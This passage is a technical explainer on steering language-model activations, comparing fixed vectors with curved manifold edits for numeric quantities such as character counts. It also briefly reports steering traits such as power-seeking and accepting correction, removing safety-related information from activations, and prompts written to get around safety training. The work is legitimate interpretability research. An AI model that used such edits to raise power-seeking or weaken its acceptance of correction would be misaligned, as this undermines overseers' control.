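| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Best single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Asking in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Leaving days out lowered the spline's score only slightly. But when days were left out for both, the spline never beat the best flat subspace, meaning a flat region of several dimensions centered on the average weekday activation. The single directions, which pass through zero, did much worse. Appapogu and colleagues found that centering matters a great deal, with the same shapes scoring higher when they passed through the average activation than when they passed through zero. Ignoring the curve therefore does not fully explain the single directions' poor scores.

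The benchmark doesn't test whether an edit produces a particular day, so an edit could score well by producing Tuesday when the experimenter wanted Friday. It also can't show how a spline would handle a large gap in a long range of numbers. To test that, researchers could fit the age curve without any problems whose answers are from 40 to 45, then try to make the model answer 43, using the curve in one trial and a chord from 39 to 46 in another. Wurgaft and colleagues left out no ages when they fitted their curve, so their results don't show which edit would come closer.

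## When is a fixed direction good enough?

One vector is good enough when all the steps it replaces point in nearly the same direction, or when the experimenter can tolerate the error if they don't. The half circle of counts from 1 to 150 shows how large that error can be. The vector in the table changes 42 into exactly 60, and the second row gives its effect at other starting counts, assuming later layers read the count from the angle.

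| Starting count | 10 | 22 | 42 | 62 | 82 | 102 | 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in count | +16 | +18 | +18 | +15 | +11 | +6 | −2 |

For starting counts within 20 of 42, the vector adds between 15 and 18, so it would work fairly well over a narrow range. Shortening the vector helps only somewhat. At a starting count of 82, a vector a tenth as long achieves 77% of its intended effect, compared with 63% for the full vector, but it still lowers the count at 132. A shorter step reduces the error from the curve bending during the edit, but it doesn't correct a vector that pointed the wrong way to begin with.

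One vector works over a much wider range if the goal is only to raise or lower the count. This one raises every starting count below about 125, so it could make a model break its lines earlier in most text, though by an uneven amount. Precision also matters less when the edit only has to move the count past a threshold. Curvature doesn't matter if the later layers respond only to a straight part of the representation, like the height of the spiral staircase.

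### A late layer with a flat boundary

The late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku meet several of these conditions. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each next-word length, both from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages vary in perpendicular subspaces, and each follows an only moderately curved path. They suggest that fewer dimensions may be enough because the range is much smaller than 150.

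To represent a combination of the two numbers, the researchers added the two averages together. If we ignore the remaining curvature and assume equal spacing, each sum is roughly

$$h \approx c + i\,a + j\,b,$$

where $i$ is the number of characters remaining, $j$ is the length of the next word, and $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length. The word fits when $i \ge j$. Moving in the direction $a - b$ changes $i - j$, so a single flat plane separates "fits" from "does not fit".

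Adding $5a$ raises the characters remaining by 5, whatever the values of $i$ and $j$. A ten-letter word would then fit if seven characters had been left, but not if only three had. In this simplified picture, adding one vector can do everything an edit along the curve could.

The plane also works fairly well on individual activations. Given one case where the model should break the line and one where it shouldn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the test used the actual next word, which isn't always the word the model predicted.

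Gurnee and colleagues didn't add a fixed vector at this layer, so it is a prediction that this would work. The edit could change the decision to break the line, but it would come too late to affect any earlier computation that used the character count.

### Predicting success before editing

We can compare the directions of same-sized steps at different places in the range. The lowest similarity is more informative than the average, because the average can be high even when a fixed direction works poorly in some places. On the half circle, the steps that add 18 have an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with their own mean, but the steps at the two ends point 79° away from it, so a vector in the mean direction would achieve little there.

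Braun found a second predictor of reliable steering in 36 datasets about the behavior and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat, which was how well the steering direction separated examples with a trait from examples without it. This result may not apply to numbers, because the datasets covered traits rather than quantities. A direction can perfectly separate counts near 10 from counts near 140 and still be wrong for changing 42 to 60.

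Sarfati and colleagues ran a test on a quantity, the mean of a list. They trained a probe to distinguish means of 300 from means of 350, then applied it to pairs of higher means, such as 400 and 450. The probe worked only on pairs close to the original one, which they attribute to curvature. A repeat of this test would need a threshold refitted for each pair, because a threshold between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side even if the means lay on a straight line.

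The experiment in *Curveball Steering* on artificial spheres of radius $10/\kappa$, described earlier, is the most direct evidence that curvature causes straight edits to fail. Straight and curved edits performed similarly when $\kappa$ was below 2, but the straight edit deteriorated badly when $\kappa$ was above about 8, especially at large doses. The curved edit was competitive or better at reaching the target group in 73% of all combinations of curvature and dose, so the straight edit was still better in some.

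*Curveball Steering* measures distortion in real models by dividing the length of the shortest path between two activations, through a learned map of the activations, by the straight-line distance between them. The ratio is 1 in a flat space, and many pairs of activations had ratios well above that. However, the ratio isn't a sensitive test for a single edit, because on a circle it is only 1.11 for a 90° change and 1.006 for the change from 42 to 60. The learned map also stretches distances where it is uncertain, so a high ratio could partly reflect sparse data.

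The same work compared the two edits on eight traits and tones, none of them quantities, in two small models. The curved edit had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, the straight edit in five, and one was a tie. For power-seeking in Llama 3.2 1B, the curved edit raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points and the straight edit by 16. For rudeness in the same model, the straight edit raised the score by 86 points out of 100 and the curved edit by 26. The better edit for a given trait also varied between models. The straight edit was slightly better at making Llama accept correction, but in Phi 3.5 mini its effect was 2 points, compared with 93 for the curved edit.

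A fixed vector can also fail for reasons unrelated to curvature. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. Each layer's score is the fraction of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right answer. Across 24 concepts with two groups of answers each, the highest layer score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Billa advises against steering if no layer scores above 0.05, and considers it likely to work if a layer scores above 0.1.

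This rule worked because the 24 concepts had similar prompts and equal numbers of answers. When Billa compared more varied tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. There are exceptions even among the 24 concepts. For example, one test of odd and even numbers scored 0.27, but steering hardly changed the answer because the vector didn't point toward the word "odd".

Billa's arithmetic task is the closest to editing a number. Gemma 2 2B solved problems such as 2 + 5, and the edit pushed its answer toward 9. A nonlinear probe recovered the right answer for 88% of problems at layer 18, but the logit lens recovered almost none before layer 21. The logit lens peaked at 69% at layer 23, which was also the best layer for steering.

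That experiment tests whether a vector can produce one particular answer, not whether it can add a chosen amount. A low score also doesn't mean that a number can't be edited when the model uses it to reach a different answer. For example, Claude uses its character count to decide whether to break a line but doesn't write the count, so the logit lens would probably miss it. Swapping count centroids in early layers still changes the decision.

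Even a vector that passes these checks needs testing at the strength the experimenter plans to use. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that vectors for behaviors had a much larger effect than control vectors of the same length, but could still damage abilities that the researchers hadn't set out to protect. The usable range of strengths depended on the behavior, direction, layer and model, and on how much damage was acceptable.

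### Does an edit have to stay on the manifold?

Many edits work even though they move the activation off the manifold. Luo and colleagues found that a concept's vector often had to be at least as long as the activation to have the desired effect. An edit that large is unlikely to resemble ordinary variation, but it can still push the text toward the concept.

Researchers also can't easily verify that an activation is on the manifold, because they only have a sample of natural activations. A point far from the sample might come from a kind of text that the sample lacks, such as the unusual prompts people write to get around a model's safety training.

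We could check an edit by searching for text that produces the edited activation. If we find none, the search may have missed it. If the text we find is nonsense, we would have to decide whether it counts as an ordinary input.

Avitan and colleagues make a more testable argument for staying on the manifold. They predict that if two edits have the same effect on their target, the one that stays on the manifold will do less damage to other information. They tested this by removing information about sycophancy, gender or safety from the activations of 13 language models. Each edit had to preserve a second kind of information, such as a person's profession when they removed gender.

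One experiment compared the proposed method, which moves only in directions that natural activations support, with a version that could move in any direction. Each had to remove one kind of information while reducing accuracy on a second kind by no more than 3 percentage points. The constrained method stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 cases, and a new probe could then predict the removed information no better than guessing, on average. The unconstrained method stayed within the limit in 30 cases, and the probe still beat guessing by almost 10 points.

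This is good evidence that the constrained procedure as a whole causes less damage, but some of the benefit may come from its step sizes rather than its direction. The constrained method adjusted each step to the distance between neighboring activations, while the unconstrained one used the same setting throughout. The researchers also measured damage with probes instead of letting the models continue from the edited activations, and they removed information rather than changing a number.

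The closest evidence for numbers is that a straight edit can produce the right mean but make the predictions too spread out. This matters if you need realistic uncertainty, but much less if you only need a larger answer. Experimenters can measure such side effects directly, without knowing whether the activation is on the manifold.

### What following the curve costs

A fixed vector can be estimated from all the labeled data together, whereas a curve needs a separate centroid for each value. Suppose that, in each direction, activations scatter around their centroid by three times the gap between neighboring centroids. With 1,000 prompts spread over 100 values, each centroid is the average of ten activations and is off by about 0.95 gaps in each direction, so a spline through every centroid would zigzag.

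The difference between the averages of the lower 500 and upper 500 prompts would be off by only 0.19 gaps. If the values lay on a straight line, that difference would be about 50 gaps long, so the error would barely change its direction. A fixed direction can therefore work better than the curve when data are scarce and the true bend is slight. A smoothing spline reduces the curve's zigzags, but too much smoothing also removes real bends.

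The labels must also describe the quantity that the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues recall that their early attempts with probes and patching made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A spline through averages with the wrong labels can be smooth but useless for editing. They warn that fitting these curves takes researchers a lot of time and becomes difficult when a concept has no obvious numeric coordinate.

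The order of the values doesn't determine how to measure the distance between them. Suppose we have centroids for 10, 100 and 1,000 and number them 1, 2 and 3. The coordinate 2.5 might stand for 550 if the spacing is even, or about 316 if it is logarithmic. To find out which, we would have to test the curve on numbers we left out when fitting it.

Beyond the last labeled value, a curve edit requires guessing how the curve continues. The simplest guess is a straight line in the curve's final direction, which makes the edit a fixed-direction edit with a well-chosen vector. On the half circle with labels only up to 120, this would add about 19 characters when we want 20. A vector averaged over the whole labeled range would add only about 4. Neither vector is reliable if the representation changes shape, as GPT-J's appears to do at 100.

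### Between a fixed vector and a full curve

A compromise is to use a few fixed vectors, each for part of the range. On the half circle, using a separate vector for each band of 40 starting counts keeps an edit that adds 18 characters within about three characters of its target. Four bands would cover all the starting counts that can be raised by 18. The experimenter then needs to know the current count only well enough to choose the right band.

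Another option is to take many short steps and choose a new direction each time, as Avitan and colleagues do. To adapt their method to a number, we would find the direction in which a probe's estimate rises fastest, keep only the part that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, take a short step, and repeat. This doesn't require a fitted curve.

The method is slower than adding a vector. Removing gender took Avitan and colleagues about eight minutes on a modern GPU, while the simplest linear methods took a few seconds. A fixed vector is most likely to need replacing where the manifold bends strongly, but they warn that the method's estimate of the local directions gets worse there, as it does where activations are sparse.

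An experimenter can also make a straight edit and then correct it, either by moving the activation to the nearest point on a fitted curve or by using the diffusion model of Luo and colleagues. The corrected activation can be natural and still represent the wrong number, so the experimenter would have to read the value again after the correction and adjust the dose.

Oozeer and colleagues train an encoder so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. An optimizer then looks for the shortest path by this measure. The method doesn't require labeling individual prompts or specifying an order, but it still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, and about 1,000 prompts per task.

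In the weekday experiment, the encoder produced nearly the same path as an exact calculation of how each step changes the output. The two paths differed by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. The exact calculation took about three minutes per path, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder. The encoder needed the full activation, because all 22 versions restricted to 64 coordinates had almost no effect on the model.

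This method suits an experimenter who mainly wants to reach a target, because its paths skipped most of the ages in between. It needs no labels to fit the geometry, but someone still has to supply an activation that represents the target. The experiments used centroids as the endpoints of each path.

### Choosing an edit

For a new quantity, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Decide how exact the result must be and what else has to stay the same. "At least 50 characters" is a much easier goal than "exactly 60".
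2. Find a token and layer where the edit can work. Replace the whole activation with one from a real prompt that has the target value. If the answer doesn't change, try other places, or several tokens at once, before fitting anything.
3. Compute centroids for values across the range, then compare the steps of the size you need. If each has a cosine similarity above about 0.95 with their mean, and their lengths are similar, try one fixed vector. On the half circle, this keeps an edit of 18 within about two characters. (The threshold comes from that calculation and has no experimental support yet.) For "more" or "less", similarities well above zero may be enough.
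4. If the model does exact arithmetic with the number, check the dials separately. The dials for the last digit can be so small that the overall similarity looks high even when they need to turn in different directions.
5. If one vector isn't accurate enough and you know the present value, swap centroids. If you know it only roughly, use a different vector for each part of the range.
6. Fit a curve if you need values that have no centroid, or a smooth path between values. Leave some values out of the fit and check that the curve can produce them.
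7. Fix the vector or curve and the dose, then test the edit on new prompts with low, middle and high starting values. Compare the intended change with the actual one, and check the spread of the answers and at least one quantity that should not have changed.
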